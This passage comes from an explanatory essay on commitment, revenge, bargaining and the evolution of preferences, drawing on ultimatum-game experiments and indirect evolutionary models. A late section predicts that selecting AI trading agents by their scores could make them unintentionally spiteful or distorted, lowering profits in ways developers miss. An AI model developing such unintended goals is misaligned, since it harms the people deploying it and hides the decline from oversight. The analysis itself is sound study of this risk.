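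In the numerical example of Friedman and Singh's model, people do the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time and misjudge whether someone is vengeful 10% of the time. Vengeful people give up 2 units of payoff to reduce the payoff of the person they punish by 4.

If one person in ten is vengeful, people cooperate only with those who look vengeful. The vengeful earn 0.418 on average. The mild are afraid to trust anyone but occasionally do so by accident, so they earn −0.036. Vengeance should therefore spread. But once more than three-quarters of people are vengeful, it is safest to cooperate with everyone. The mild then earn 0.855, compared with 0.760 for the vengeful, who lose some of their earnings whenever they punish someone who cheated them by accident. Vengeance should then become less common.

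Friedman and Singh find two states that can last. In one, vengeful and mild people live side by side with equal payoffs, and most people trust and cooperate. In the other, nobody is vengeful or trusts anyone. A few vengeful people can't change the second state, because when vengeance is very rare, anyone who looks vengeful is probably a mild person whom others have misjudged. Friedman and Singh suggest that vengeance might first spread in small groups, where people meet repeatedly.

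They also work out how strong a vengeful person's anger should be. Acting on stronger anger takes more resources, but stronger anger is easier to see. In their model, the chance of misjudging someone is ½ × exp(−*kv*²), where *v* is the amount a vengeful person spends on punishment and *k* is higher when people are better at reading each other. Vengeful people spend about 4.5 on punishment when *k* is 0.1, but only about 1.4 when *k* is 0.5. So the level of vengeance that lasts is lower when people are better at reading each other. Despite this skill, people misjudge others more often, about 19% of the time instead of 7%, because milder anger is harder to see.

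These results depend on mild people being unable to fake vengefulness. Friedman and Singh leave open what would stop such faking from spreading in a large population.

### Can people see it in a face?

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1987 and 1988 that emotions, particularly anger, serve as commitment devices, since people are wary of taking advantage of someone with a hot temper. By the formula above, the outward signs of such a temper can be imperfect, as long as others recognise them often enough. Van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues point out in *Predictably Angry* (2014) that this is difficult, because people get angry only after someone has treated them badly, so others have to judge who will get angry before there is any anger to see.

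To test whether strangers can do this, they first had 131 pairs of people in Tilburg play an ultimatum game over €9. The proposer could offer the responder either €2 or €5 and keep the rest. The responder could accept the offer or reject it, which left both with nothing. Rejecting €2 is a small act of revenge, since it costs the responder €2 and the proposer €7. All 62 responders offered €5 accepted. Of the 69 offered €2, 20 rejected it.

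Before the responders knew what game they would play, the experimenters photographed them with a neutral expression. They also filmed the responders reading aloud instructions for replacing a printer cartridge, and then acting out a series of emotions, including anger. Later, 304 observers in Amsterdam, who were very unlikely to know any of the responders, looked at 20 pairs of photos or short silent videos. Each pair showed one person who had rejected €2 and one who had accepted it, and the observer had to pick the one who had rejected it. Observers earned €5 for each correct answer in four randomly chosen pairs.

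Observers who saw photos were right almost 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who saw videos were right 51.7% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. The experimenters had also filmed some responders during the game and used software to measure how angry they looked when the low offer arrived. For the angriest quarter of those who rejected it, observers were right about 60% of the time with both photos and videos. The published version, *Predictably angry* (2018), describes the photo result as 10% better than random guessing and confirms that responders who got angry at a low offer were more likely to reject it.

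The effect is real but small. Observers who recognised one rejecter in ten and guessed the rest would be right 55% of the time. In this game, a responder gets €3 less from the low offer than from the higher one, and loses another €2 by rejecting it. By the formula above, a taste for revenge would pay only if proposers recognised more than two vengeful responders in five. Observers who did that well would be right more than 70% of the time, but the actual observers were far less accurate, even with the angriest responders.

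It is reasonable here to assume, as the formula does, that attackers who can't tell victims apart will attack. Of the 69 responders, 49 accepted the low offer of €2, so a proposer who couldn't tell responders apart could expect about €4.97 from offering €2 but only €4 from offering €5.

Faces may hold more information than the observers used. Responders with less symmetrical faces were more likely to get angry and to reject the low offer. Always picking the less symmetrical face would have been right 69% of the time, which is close to the level needed. But this figure comes from only 20 rejecters, and the researchers looked at several facial features, so the result may be partly luck.

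Another experiment found no facial sign of a responder's minimum acceptable offer that was both reliable and recognised. As van Leeuwen and colleagues describe it, Jaschke and colleagues (2013) showed proposers photos of responders who had stated the lowest offer they would accept. Proposers offered more to people who looked trustworthy, although those people had not set a higher minimum. Dominant-looking people were willing to accept less, but proposers didn't take advantage of this.

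In everyday life, people often know one another's tempers from experience. Chen, Hopfensitz and colleagues write that people with a known tendency to get angry are treated better in bargaining. Such a reputation probably deters others better than the shape of a stranger's face, although it takes time to build and doesn't help someone who has only just changed their preferences.

An angry expression can also affect strangers directly. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (Reed and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which proposers in an ultimatum game saw a written demand and a film clip of an angry or neutral face. When the demand was for 70% of the money, proposers offered more if the face was angry. When it was for an even split, which was a credible demand anyway, the expression made no difference. But van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that the people in the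 clips were actors who never had to decide whether to reject an offer. They got better offers by looking angry, whether or not they would have given up money for revenge.

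## Bargainers who refuse to settle for less

A taste for revenge helps people keep what they already have. When two people bargain over something new, a different change of preferences can win one of them a larger share. Suppose Ann and Ben have to divide 100 and both get nothing if they disagree. Assume that they split it evenly if both just want as much money as possible.

Now suppose Ann comes to feel so strongly about getting 80 that she would truly rather have nothing than less. Ben is still flexible and can see how she feels, so he takes 20 rather than nothing. Ann gets 80, which is 30 more than before by her original preferences. But if Ben changes in the same way, their demands add up to 160, and both get nothing. Each cell of the table lists Ann's payoff first.

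| | Ben is flexible | Ben is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann is flexible** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **Ann is stubborn** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

In the quantity market, each owner did better with a sales contract whatever the rival's owner did, but stubbornness helps a bargainer only against a flexible partner. If Ben is stubborn, Ann does better to stay flexible and take 20.

Ben also has to know that Ann is stubborn. If he thinks she is flexible and he holds out for an even split, she refuses and gets nothing. If all her partners are flexible and recognise her stubbornness with probability *p*, she gets 80*p* on average, which is more than 50 only if *p* is above 0.625. In the revenge example, attackers had to recognise a vengeful victim only a third of the time. Stubbornness has to be recognised more often because Ann loses an even split whenever a partner misjudges her.

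### How many people can be stubborn

If stubbornness pays, other people will want to try it too. Suppose a share *s* of a large population is stubborn, people meet at random, and everyone can see who is stubborn. The average payoffs are

stubborn: 80 × (1 − *s*)

flexible: 20 × *s* + 50 × (1 − *s*) = 50 − 30*s*

Stubborn and flexible people earn the same on average when 80 − 80*s* = 50 − 30*s*, so *s* is 0.6. If fewer than 60% of people are stubborn, the stubborn earn more, and flexible people have a reason to change. If more than 60% are, the flexible earn more. At exactly 60%, everyone averages 32 and nobody gains by switching.

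Two stubborn people meet 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and those meetings produce nothing. If nobody were stubborn, everyone would average 50, which is 18 more than even the stubborn get now.

By the same calculation, if stubborn people insist on an amount *D* greater than 50, their share of the population in equilibrium is (*D* − 50)/50.

| Stubborn people demand | Share who are stubborn | Meetings that fail | Average payoff |
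|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Greedier demands lead to more stubborn people, because someone who gives way to a demand for 90 out of 100 gets only 10, and so has less to lose by being stubborn as well.

People as a group do better when stubbornness is harder to recognise. Suppose flexible people recognise a stubborn partner only 70% of the time, and when they don't, they hold out for an even split and get nothing. By the same method, only 30% of people are then stubborn, about 22% of meetings fail and everyone averages 39. Ann wants Ben to see that she is stubborn, but people are poorer when everyone's stubbornness is visible, much as the two firms were when their contracts became visible.

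### Why deterrence wastes less

Nobody has to carry out a threat of revenge that works, so a visible taste for revenge costs its owners something only when the threat fails because an attacker doesn't notice or doesn't care. (Some researchers hope to make such failures harmless in AI systems by giving them an extra goal for threats to aim at.)

Two stubborn bargainers lose everything when their demands add up to more than there is to divide, even if neither makes a mistake and each knows exactly what the other will accept. Making preferences easier to observe reduces the losses from revenge, but it can't produce a deal here.

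Ann's preference could instead depend on her partner. If she insisted on 80 only from flexible partners and was content with half from anyone who shared her preferences, two such people would get 50 each. But each would have to see how the other's demand depends on the partner, which is harder than seeing that someone is stubborn.

### Who commits first

If Ann becomes stubborn first and Ben finds out in time, he has no reason to follow, because he would get 0 instead of 20. If Ben changes first, he gets the 80. Each therefore wants to commit first and to make sure the other finds out before committing too.

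If they must decide at the same time, neither knows who should give way. In one equilibrium, each becomes stubborn with probability 0.6, which gives the same average of 32 and the same 36% failure rate as in the population.

It also matters whether a commitment can fail. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, review models of this. When each side can back down at a known cost, bargainers normally reach agreement, and commitments affect only how they divide the money. In a 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, attempts to commit succeed only some of the time, and both sides try to claim everything, because if the other side's attempt succeeds, there is nothing left to win, and if it fails, claiming everything may win the whole amount.

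### When the proposer can see the minimum

In an ultimatum game like the one in Tilburg, a responder who cares only about money will accept almost any offer, so a proposer who knows this will offer almost nothing. A responder who dislikes unfair offers enough to reject them can get more, because a proposer who knows this has to offer enough to avoid rejection. The dislike works as a commitment, just as Ann's stubbornness does.

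Chlaß and Miettinen tested how much it helps responders if proposers can see the smallest offer a responder will accept. They paired 288 students in Jena and had each pair divide 12 euros. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Students kept the same role for 16 rounds and had a new partner each round.

A third of them played an ordinary ultimatum game in which the responder set a minimum acceptable offer and the proposer made an offer without seeing it. In the second version, the proposer saw the responder's minimum before making an offer. The responder could later raise the minimum but not lower it. In the third version, both players set binding minimums at the same time and saw each other's before the proposer made an offer.

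If everyone cares only about money, the responder in the second version should demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer with 2, the same as if they disagreed. The prediction is the same for the third version, where both players can commit at the same time, because the proposer gains nothing by committing. The proposer sees the responder's minimum before making an offer and can keep the rest. If the minimum is 5, the proposer can keep 7 without any commitment. If it is 7 and the proposer has committed to at least 6, they can't agree, and the proposer gets 2 instead of 5.

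The table compares these predictions with what players earned by the final round. Amounts are in euros, with the proposer's listed first. The earnings are regression estimates, so the last row adds up to slightly more than 12.

| Who could commit | Predicted | Estimated in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12, 0 | 5.9, 3.6 |
| Responder only | 2, 10 | 5.7, 5.9 |
| Both | 2, 10 | 6.1, 6.0 |

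Responders earned about 2.3 euros more when proposers could see their minimum. Proposers lost almost nothing, because the extra money came mostly from talks that would otherwise have failed. By the final round, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game when only the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely when both could. Judging by the earnings, about a quarter of the ordinary games still ended without a deal, while nearly all the games with commitment ended with one.

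This result is surprising given the game between Ann and Ben, in which visible demands on both sides cause failures. The difference is that the students rarely demanded much more than half. Responders most often committed to exactly 6 euros, and nobody committed to 10, although seven proposers tried to keep 10 or more for themselves. When both sides could commit, almost everyone eventually chose 5 or 6, so the demands were compatible. The students learned this over time, with the agreement rate rising by nearly two percentage points a round.

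One explanation is that proposers would have punished a greedier responder. Chlaß and Miettinen show that the results fit a model in which people turn spiteful towards someone who has ruled out an equal share for them. If a proposer would give up 2 euros to take 3 from such a responder, any commitment above 6 leads to disagreement. For example, a demand for 7 leaves the proposer with 5 euros, 3 more than disagreement would. Refusing it means giving up 3 euros to take 7 from the responder, a better rate than the proposer requires. A responder who commits may therefore be facing a proposer who already has a strong preference against unfairness.

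In this experiment the computer enforced the minimum, so nobody could back down. In an experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong (2024), as Chlaß and Miettinen describe it, responders chose both a minimum and a penalty they would pay for accepting less. They often chose a penalty too small to hold them to their minimum, and proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough. Those responders also ignored whether the proposer had committed. In the computer-enforced experiment, responders made ambitious demands less often if the proposer could commit too, presumably because neither side could have backed down from a clash. The experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

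### Sending someone else to bargain

A responder who can't become stubborn could send a stubborn delegate instead. As with managers' contracts, this should help only if the proposer can see what the delegate wants. A proposer should gain nothing from sending a delegate in an ultimatum game, because the responder already has to accept or reject the offer as it stands.

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether using one was required or optional. Responders who used a delegate unobserved got a smaller share than those who bargained for themselves, because proposers seemed to expect the delegate to accept tougher offers. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, delegates helped whichever side used them when the other side could see the delegates' incentives.

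The responders' results fit the theory, except that they did worse with a delegate whose preferences the proposer could not observe than with no delegate. Proposers guessed that such a delegate would accept less, perhaps because a hired negotiator seems less likely than an insulted responder to turn down money out of anger.

The proposers' gain needs another explanation. Sutan and Vranceanu, in *Lying about Delegation*, suggest that responders could no longer blame the proposer for a low offer, or did not want to punish the delegate. If so, delegation changed how responders saw the situation and made them less willing to reject the offer, rather than making the proposer's demand firmer. The experiment also favored delegation, because the delegate's pay came on top of the amount that the players were dividing.

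If responders are more lenient with delegates, a proposer might gain by pretending to have one. Sutan and Vranceanu allowed this in an experiment with 255 participants in Dijon. Proposers had 200 units to share and could delegate the decision, make it themselves and admit it, or make it themselves and claim to have delegated it. If the responder accepted, a proposer who lied kept 160, gave the responder 30 and paid 10 to a third person for acting as the scapegoat. A proposer who actually delegated could keep at most 140.

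Many proposers lied, and responders accepted poor offers more readily when such lies were possible, even though everyone knew the rules. Acceptance was highest when the third person could refuse to be a scapegoat, and a fifth of them did refuse. The liars were mimicking proposers who had delegated, which seems to have worked because some of the delegates were real.

Delegates don't always help the side that hires them. In an experiment in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), agents competed to be hired by proposers, and responders received higher offers when proposers had to use an agent. The researchers think the agents' contracts and the responders' power to reject offers explain much of the difference from earlier results. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people gained most when they delegated to an AI, but the AI made proposals that benefited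 both sides rather than holding out for more.

### A dislike of unfair offers that nobody can see

A responder's feelings about unfairness may affect offers even if proposers can't tell who has them. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) studies a simplified ultimatum game in which the proposer can offer either half or a very small amount. Some people care only about money and accept both offers. Others enjoy rejecting the small offer enough to turn it down, although they are happy to make such offers themselves. Proposers know how many people of each kind there are but not which kind they are facing.

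In an earlier model, Güth and Yaari (1992) assumed that proposers could recognise resentful responders. Huck and Oechssler doubt this because every responder has a reason to look resentful.

Suppose there are ten people, the amount is 100, and the small offer is 5. Everyone makes one offer to each of the other nine. If all ten care only about money, they all make small offers, and each earns 9 × 95 + 9 × 5 = 900. If one of them comes to resent unfair offers, she rejects nine offers of 5 and earns 855. But each of the others loses 95 when she rejects their offer, and so earns 805.

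Resentment has left her 45 worse off by her original preferences, but she is still ahead of everyone else, so under the indirect evolutionary approach resentment will spread. She loses 5 for each other person in the group, and each of them loses 95 because of her, so she stays ahead only while her total losses are below 95, which means in groups of fewer than 20 people.

In the group of ten, each of the first four people to become resentful loses 45, because proposers still earn most by making small offers. Once a fifth person becomes resentful, a proposer who cares only about money faces five people who would reject a small offer and four who would accept it. That proposer expects 4 × 95 = 380 from small offers but 9 × 50 = 450 from even splits, and so switches to even splits. This raises the fifth person's earnings from 520 to 725. With six resentful people, everyone offers half.

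A change of preferences that nobody can detect in an individual can still work as a commitment if it noticeably changes what proposers expect from people in general. Someone who resents unfair offers just loses money in a group where nobody else does. It also helps that proposers in this model know exactly how common resentment is, which Huck and Oechssler admit is a demanding assumption.

In populations of 20 or more, the outcome depends on how many people are resentful at the start. But if a large population lives in groups of fewer than 20, and people occasionally change type or move between groups, almost all offers are fair in the long run. Huck and Oechssler think this case is more relevant if humans evolved in small groups.

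Their proposers offer half because they fear rejection and would keep more if they could. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007) reached a similar result in *Reciprocity*, which models people who sometimes play an ultimatum game and sometimes a dictator game, in which the other side cannot refuse. These people have the same social preferences in both games, and they evolve a strong taste for returning good or bad treatment but little interest in equality for its own sake.

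## Preferences that spread by selection

In Huck and Oechssler's model, resentment of unfair offers spreads through groups because the people who have it end up with more money than their neighbours, not because anyone decides to adopt it. The model uses the indirect evolutionary approach, which the economists Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Others have since applied the approach to altruism, spite, overconfidence and firms' preference for high sales.

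In each round of an indirect evolutionary model, people choose the actions that best serve their preferences. Preferences whose holders earn more than average then become more common. Selection changes people's actions only by changing their preferences, which is why the approach is called "indirect". In older evolutionary models, each individual carries out a fixed action, and selection acts directly on those actions.

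Behaviour adapts faster than preferences. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), preferences stay fixed in the short run while people settle into an equilibrium, and change only in the long run. Successful preferences may spread because children inherit them or other people copy them. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) add that successful individuals may just take part in a larger share of all dealings, as a growing firm does.

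Selection involves no foresight. The man facing the robber worked out beforehand what the drug would do for him, but in these models a bad preference disappears only after it has harmed the people who have it.

### Resentment that others can see

Güth and Yaari applied the method to ultimatum bargaining. In their model, as Noeske (2011) explains in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs*, some people tend to reject unfair offers, and everyone can see who they are. These people do better materially than the opportunists, who accept any offer.

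This example uses the amounts from Huck and Oechssler's game, in which the proposer offers either 50 or 5 out of 100. In each generation, everyone in a large population proposes once and responds once, with random partners. Proposers offer 50 if they can see that the responder is resentful, and 5 otherwise. Resentful people and opportunists therefore earn the same when they propose, but when they respond, resentful people get 50 and opportunists get 5.

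| Share who are resentful | A resentful person earns | An opportunist earns |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 145 | 100 |
| Half | 122.5 | 77.5 |
| Almost everybody | 100 | 55 |

When proposers can tell who is resentful, resentful people always earn 45 more than the others. If each type multiplies in proportion to its earnings, resentment grows from 1% of the population to more than half in 12 generations, and to over 99% in 21. When proposers can't tell, the first person to become resentful loses 5 on each offer she rejects, and the trait can spread from one person only in groups of fewer than 20.

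Nobody in this version ever rejects an offer, because proposers never make an unfair offer to someone who would refuse it. Resentment therefore doesn't change the total amount of money. Once everyone is resentful, each person earns 100, the same as when nobody was. The early gains came from opportunists, so those gains end when no opportunists are left. Even so, any one person who then stopped being resentful would earn only 55.

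Noeske points out that the reciprocity in Güth and Yaari's model is rather limited, because people get no satisfaction from making fair offers themselves. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) extended the idea to people who harm those who have harmed them, even though it is too late to prevent the damage. These people also reproduce more successfully, for much the same reason that a visible taste for revenge can protect a victim.

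### Why a small distortion pays

Heifetz and colleagues show that these results extend well beyond specially chosen pairs of preferences and games. In almost every game of a broad class, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences, some amount of the distortion raises the player's material payoff if the other players can see it.

Let *x* be the player's action, *y* the opponent's action, and π(*x*, *y*) the player's material payoff. Let *t* measure how far the player's preferences depart from material payoff, so that *t* = 0 means no departure. Both actions depend on *t*, because the opponent sees the player's preferences and responds. As *t* changes, the player's material payoff changes at the rate

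dπ/d*t* = (∂π/∂*x*) × (d*x*/d*t*) + (∂π/∂*y*) × (d*y*/d*t*).

The term with *x* is the effect of the player's own change in behaviour, and the term with *y* is the effect of the opponent's reaction. At *t* = 0 the player is already choosing the *x* that makes π as large as possible, so ∂π/∂*x* is zero, just as the ground is level at the top of a hill. That leaves

dπ/d*t* = (∂π/∂*y*) × (d*y*/d*t*).

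This is zero only if the opponent's action makes no difference to the player at the margin, or if the opponent doesn't react. Otherwise a small distortion raises the player's payoff in one direction and lowers it in the other. The loss from the player's own mistake grows with the square of *t*, so it is tiny when *t* is small.

The quantity market makes a good example. The price is 100 minus total output, a unit costs 40, and two profit-maximising firms make 20 units and earn 400 each. Suppose one firm acts as if its units cost 40 − *t*. If the rival sees this, the firm makes 20 + 2*t*/3 units and the rival makes 20 − *t*/3, so the firm's true profit is

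(20 − *t*/3)(20 + 2*t*/3) = 400 + 20*t*/3 − 2*t*²/9.

When *t* is 0, each extra unit the rival makes lowers the firm's profit by 20. The rival makes a third of a unit less for each unit of *t*, so the firm's profit initially rises by 20/3 per unit of *t*, which is the 20/3 in the formula. If the rival doesn't notice and keeps making 20 units, the firm makes 20 + *t*/2 units and earns 400 − *t*²/4.

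| The firm acts as if a unit costs | Profit if the rival sees and adjusts | Profit if the rival stays at 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 | 400 |
| 39 | 406.44 | 399.75 |
| 35 | 427.78 | 393.75 |
| 25 | 450 | 343.75 |
| 10 | 400 | 175 |

A firm that acts as if units cost 39 gains 6.44 when its rival notices and loses only 0.25 when it doesn't. If each rival either sees the distortion fully or misses it, the firm comes out ahead as long as at least about one rival in 26 sees it. A firm that acts as if units cost 25 needs more than half of its rivals to see it. So a small change in preferences can be profitable even when others rarely notice it, though it gains less than a large one that everyone sees. Ann had no similar low-risk version of her stubbornness about getting 80, because she got nothing if her partner misjudged her at all.

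### How far selection goes

The argument so far explains why selection moves a population away from pure profit-seeking, but not which preferences the population ends up with. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) answers that question for games in which selection can eliminate preferences step by step until only one is left.

In the quantity market, a firm's most profitable *t* is 15 minus a quarter of its rival's. Suppose a large population of firms starts with values of *t* anywhere between 0 and 30. Whatever rival a firm meets, its best *t* lies between 7.5 and 15. Firms below 7.5 always earn less than a firm at 7.5, and firms above 15 always earn less than a firm at 15, so both groups die out. Against the remaining firms, the best *t* lies between 11.25 and about 13.1. Once firms outside that range die out too, the best *t* lies between about 11.7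 and 12.2. The range keeps narrowing until every firm has a *t* of 12 and acts as if its units cost 28.

Selection leads firms to the same outcome that two owners reached by choosing sales contracts for their managers, but without any owner doing the calculation. Each firm earns 288 instead of 400. A firm that saw its costs correctly would now earn only 256 against one of the others, less than the 288 they earn against each other, so firms like it could not spread through the population again.

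Heifetz and colleagues describe the distortion as optimism. A firm that overestimates the price by 12 makes the same choices as one that underestimates its unit cost by 12. Their formula also covers joint work, where one person's effort benefits a partner and encourages them to work harder. Moderate optimists take over there as well. Extreme optimists do worse in both settings, because the losses from their own mistakes grow faster than the gains from the other side's reaction.

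### What the theorem assumes

The general theorem in *What to maximize if you must* applies to any finite number of players. It assumes that players can see each other's preferences, that actions can vary continuously, as output or effort can, and that payoffs change smoothly with those actions. The players must also be at an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, nobody's action is at the limit of its range, and no other equilibrium is arbitrarily close.

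"Almost every" is used in a technical sense here, meaning that exceptions exist but a slight change to the payoffs or the distortion normally removes them. One exception is a firm that takes pleasure in its rival's output but has no wish to influence it. This firm makes the same choices as it would without that pleasure, so it gains nothing. Under the theorem, some amount of a distortion helps, but not necessarily every amount, and the helpful amount may be spite where one expected altruism.

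The hill-top argument fails when players have only a few actions to choose from. In the game between Row and Column, a distaste for Down has no effect until it exceeds 1, and then Row gains 2 all at once. Large changes in preferences can benefit a player in such games, but one has to work out each case separately. Indefinitely repeated games are also difficult, because they usually have so many equilibria that one can't tell which one a small change in preferences would lead to.

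The same difficulty prevented Heifetz and colleagues from proving a general result for preferences that others see imperfectly. Instead they worked through a version of the optimism game in which each player sees the other's optimism plus a random error that can't exceed a fixed size. Optimism still survives, and in the long run it settles at the same level as when everyone sees it perfectly. The limit on the error matters because it lets players tell some optimists from realists with certainty. In related models where nobody can see anything about anyone's preferences, material self-interest is stable. Mimicry is a further threat. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2020) notes that people who fake a useful preference get its benefits without its disadvantages.

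### Which preferences can arise

The results also depend on which preferences the model allows. The firms above could differ only in how they perceived costs or prices. Suppose a new kind of firm appears that doesn't care what happens, and so is willing to make any quantity. It makes 24 units against the existing firms, as they do, and earns 288. When two of the new firms meet, they make 15 units each and earn 450. The new firms spread because they always earn at least as much as the existing firms, and earn more when they meet each other.

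Biologists and economists call this a secret handshake. In *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, Herold and Kuzmics (2009) explain how Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) used a similar argument to show that only efficient outcomes are stable if any preference over outcomes can arise and others can see it. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make everyone better off, so firms earning 288 each could not last.

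Herold and Kuzmics then allow preferences that depend on who the opponent is, which changes the conclusion again. If existing firms hate any firm with different preferences, they can flood the market whenever they meet one, so that the newcomer earns nothing. The existing firms lose money too, but rarely, because newcomers are rare. Such a population can sustain almost any arrangement, efficient or not, as long as its members earn more than the least that others could force on them. The approach therefore predicts very little unless there is a reason to rule out certain preferences. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), where people can choose their partners, selfish preferences and preferences for efficiency can each fail to prevail.

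### Rivals who don't respond

All these models assume that people play an equilibrium given their own preferences and everyone else's. Berninghaus and colleagues defend this by supposing that people learn to respond to one another much faster than preferences evolve. That addresses the worry that people might not find the equilibrium, but not the problem of agents who have no interest in responding.

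DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) raise this objection in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. In their main example, each player chooses a number *a* and gets a payoff of

*a* × (*κ* × the other player's number + *m* − *a*).

Each player's action hurts the other when *κ* is negative and helps the other when *κ* is positive. With *κ* = −1 and *m* = 60, the game is the quantity market. Some players, whom DiGiovanni and colleagues call rational, maximise their own payoff plus α times the other player's, and respond to whoever they meet. A positive α is altruism and a negative one is spite. Earlier work by Possajennikov found that if all players are of this kind, the only stable value is α = *κ*/(2 − *κ*). In the quantity market that is −1/3, so firms are mildly spiteful, and each makes 22.5 units and earns 337.5.

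Spite works because the rival responds by producing less. A firm with an α of −1/3 makes 24 units against a profit maximiser, which cuts back to 18. The spiteful firm earns 432 and its rival 324. But if the rival makes 20 units whatever firm it faces, the spiteful firm makes about 23.3 units and earns 389, less than the 400 it would earn without spite. The rival earns 333, more than it would by responding. Ignoring the other side's preferences is itself a commitment, and here it removes the advantage of spite.

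DiGiovanni and colleagues let fixed actions compete with rational strategies and found that several populations could last, though none securely. If every firm always makes 20 units, profit maximisers who respond to their rivals do equally well, so selection doesn't remove them and they can spread by chance. The same is true of firms that always make 22.5 units if they enter a population of rational, mildly spiteful firms.

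They then added a small penalty for thinking. It applies to rational players, who have to work out a response to each opponent, but not to players with a fixed action. The penalty is no larger for a spiteful player than for a selfish one. However small it is, the only stable population is now one in which everyone always plays the equilibrium action of the original game, so altruism and spite both disappear even though players can see each other's preferences. In the quantity market, firms that always make 22.5 units earn the same as spiteful ones but avoid the penalty, so they replace them. These firms don't last either, because against a firm making 22.5 units, a firm that always makes 18.75 earns about 352, while one that also makes 22.5 earns 337.5. The only output at which no firm can do better by changing is 20 units.

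### One preference for many games

DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open the possibility that altruism and spite can evolve. An agent that relies on fixed actions has to learn and remember a different one for each game it faces, while a rational agent can use the same degree of altruism or spite in all of them.

To test this, they simulated populations of ten players over 30 rounds. Players divided their time between two versions of the game with different values of *κ*. In each round, a player usually switched to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population, and occasionally to a random strategy. Each separate action or preference setting that a strategy used lowered its payoff by 0.001 or 0.002 in most of the experiments, and being rational lowered it by a further 0.00001. For comparison, a player in the game with almost no interaction earns about 0.25.

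In one experiment, players spent half their time in a game where they hardly affected each other. The population became spiteful when the other game involved strong harm and altruistic when it involved strong help. Neither preference developed noticeably when *κ* in the other game was between −0.1 and 0.1.

The mix of games affected preferences nonlinearly. When one game was as harmful as the other was helpful and players met both equally often, the population ended up somewhat altruistic. But when one game was very harmful (*κ* = −0.75) and the other slightly helpful (*κ* = 0.05), even a small share of harmful games made players spiteful in both. Raising that share above about 10% made little difference.

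These simulations show that altruism and spite can return, but not that they normally would. In most of the experiments, DiGiovanni and colleagues set the cost of each extra action to roughly the lowest value that made rational strategies win almost every time. This was at least a hundred times the cost of being rational, which they acknowledge may look unrealistically large. They argue that an agent develops a general way of making decisions once, but has to keep learning separate habits and recognising when each applies. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured these costs, and the outcome is sensitive to them. With intermediate costs, the population switched back and forth between rational players and players with fixed actions.

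Penalties for complexity also weaken the secret handshake. An agent that behaves differently with its own kind than with everyone else needs a more complicated strategy than one that always does the same thing. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, in a single game, this penalty keeps such agents from invading a population that always plays the original equilibrium. They conjecture that something similar holds across many games.

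### Choosing AI systems by their scores

AI developers also keep what performs well and discard the rest. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour according to the rewards it receives, resembles selection by payoff. Developers often penalise complicated strategies during training, and some researchers think neural networks favour simple solutions even without such a penalty. Agents trained together might therefore develop altruism or spite that nobody intended. DiGiovanni and colleagues derived this prediction from their model and did not test it on trained agents.

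Suppose a developer runs thousands of trading agents against one another in the quantity market and repeatedly copies the most profitable. If the agents can learn one another's habits and respond to them, the developer may end up with agents that act as if units cost 28, even though it rewarded only true profit. At each stage, the copied agents earned more than the ones they replaced. Yet average profit falls from 400 to 288, and a developer who looks only at rankings would miss the decline.

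Such an agent may also do worse outside the group it trained in. Against a rival that makes 20 units whatever the agent does, an agent that acts as if units cost 28 earns 364, while a plain profit maximiser earns 400. A developer who expects to use agents among strangers could test them against opponents that don't react, where a distorted goal has no advantage. But that test would favour the wrong agents if the real opponents will study them and respond.

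If the simulations are a good guide, the choice of training tasks matters too. A developer might train agents mostly on mildly cooperative tasks and include a few highly competitive ones. If learning a separate habit for each task is difficult enough, the competitive tasks could make the agents spiteful in the cooperative ones as well. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) applies the indirect evolutionary approach to the people who use AI agents, who are also subject to selection.

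## Preferences that are hidden, half seen or faked

In most of these cases, adopting different preferences helps only because rivals can see them. In practice, rivals often have to guess, because firms keep contracts private, people show their tempers only now and then, and anyone who gains from looking stubborn has a reason to pretend.

### Contracts that rivals can't see

In the quantity market, an owner gained from a visible sales contract because the rival cut its output to 15 units. Suppose the contract is secret, but the rival guesses that the owner has written it and makes 15 units anyway. The owner would then do better to write an ordinary profit contract. The rival can work this out, so it won't make 15 units.

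The same reasoning applies to any other guess. A secret contract can't change what the rival does, so the owner may as well have the manager choose the most profitable reply to whatever the rival is doing. If both owners do this, both firms make 20 units, as they would with no managers. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued more generally that secret contracts don't change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes.

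A public contract is no better if the owner can quietly rewrite it, because a rival who expects this will ignore the published version.

Katz's negative result holds only if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between owner and manager, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. He thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, terms that an owner writes only to motivate the manager or to share risk can also commit the firm. For example, an owner might tie the manager's pay to revenue because the manager can't control costs. A rival who knows the industry could guess this arrangement without seeing the contract, and the owner would have less reason to cancel it in secret.

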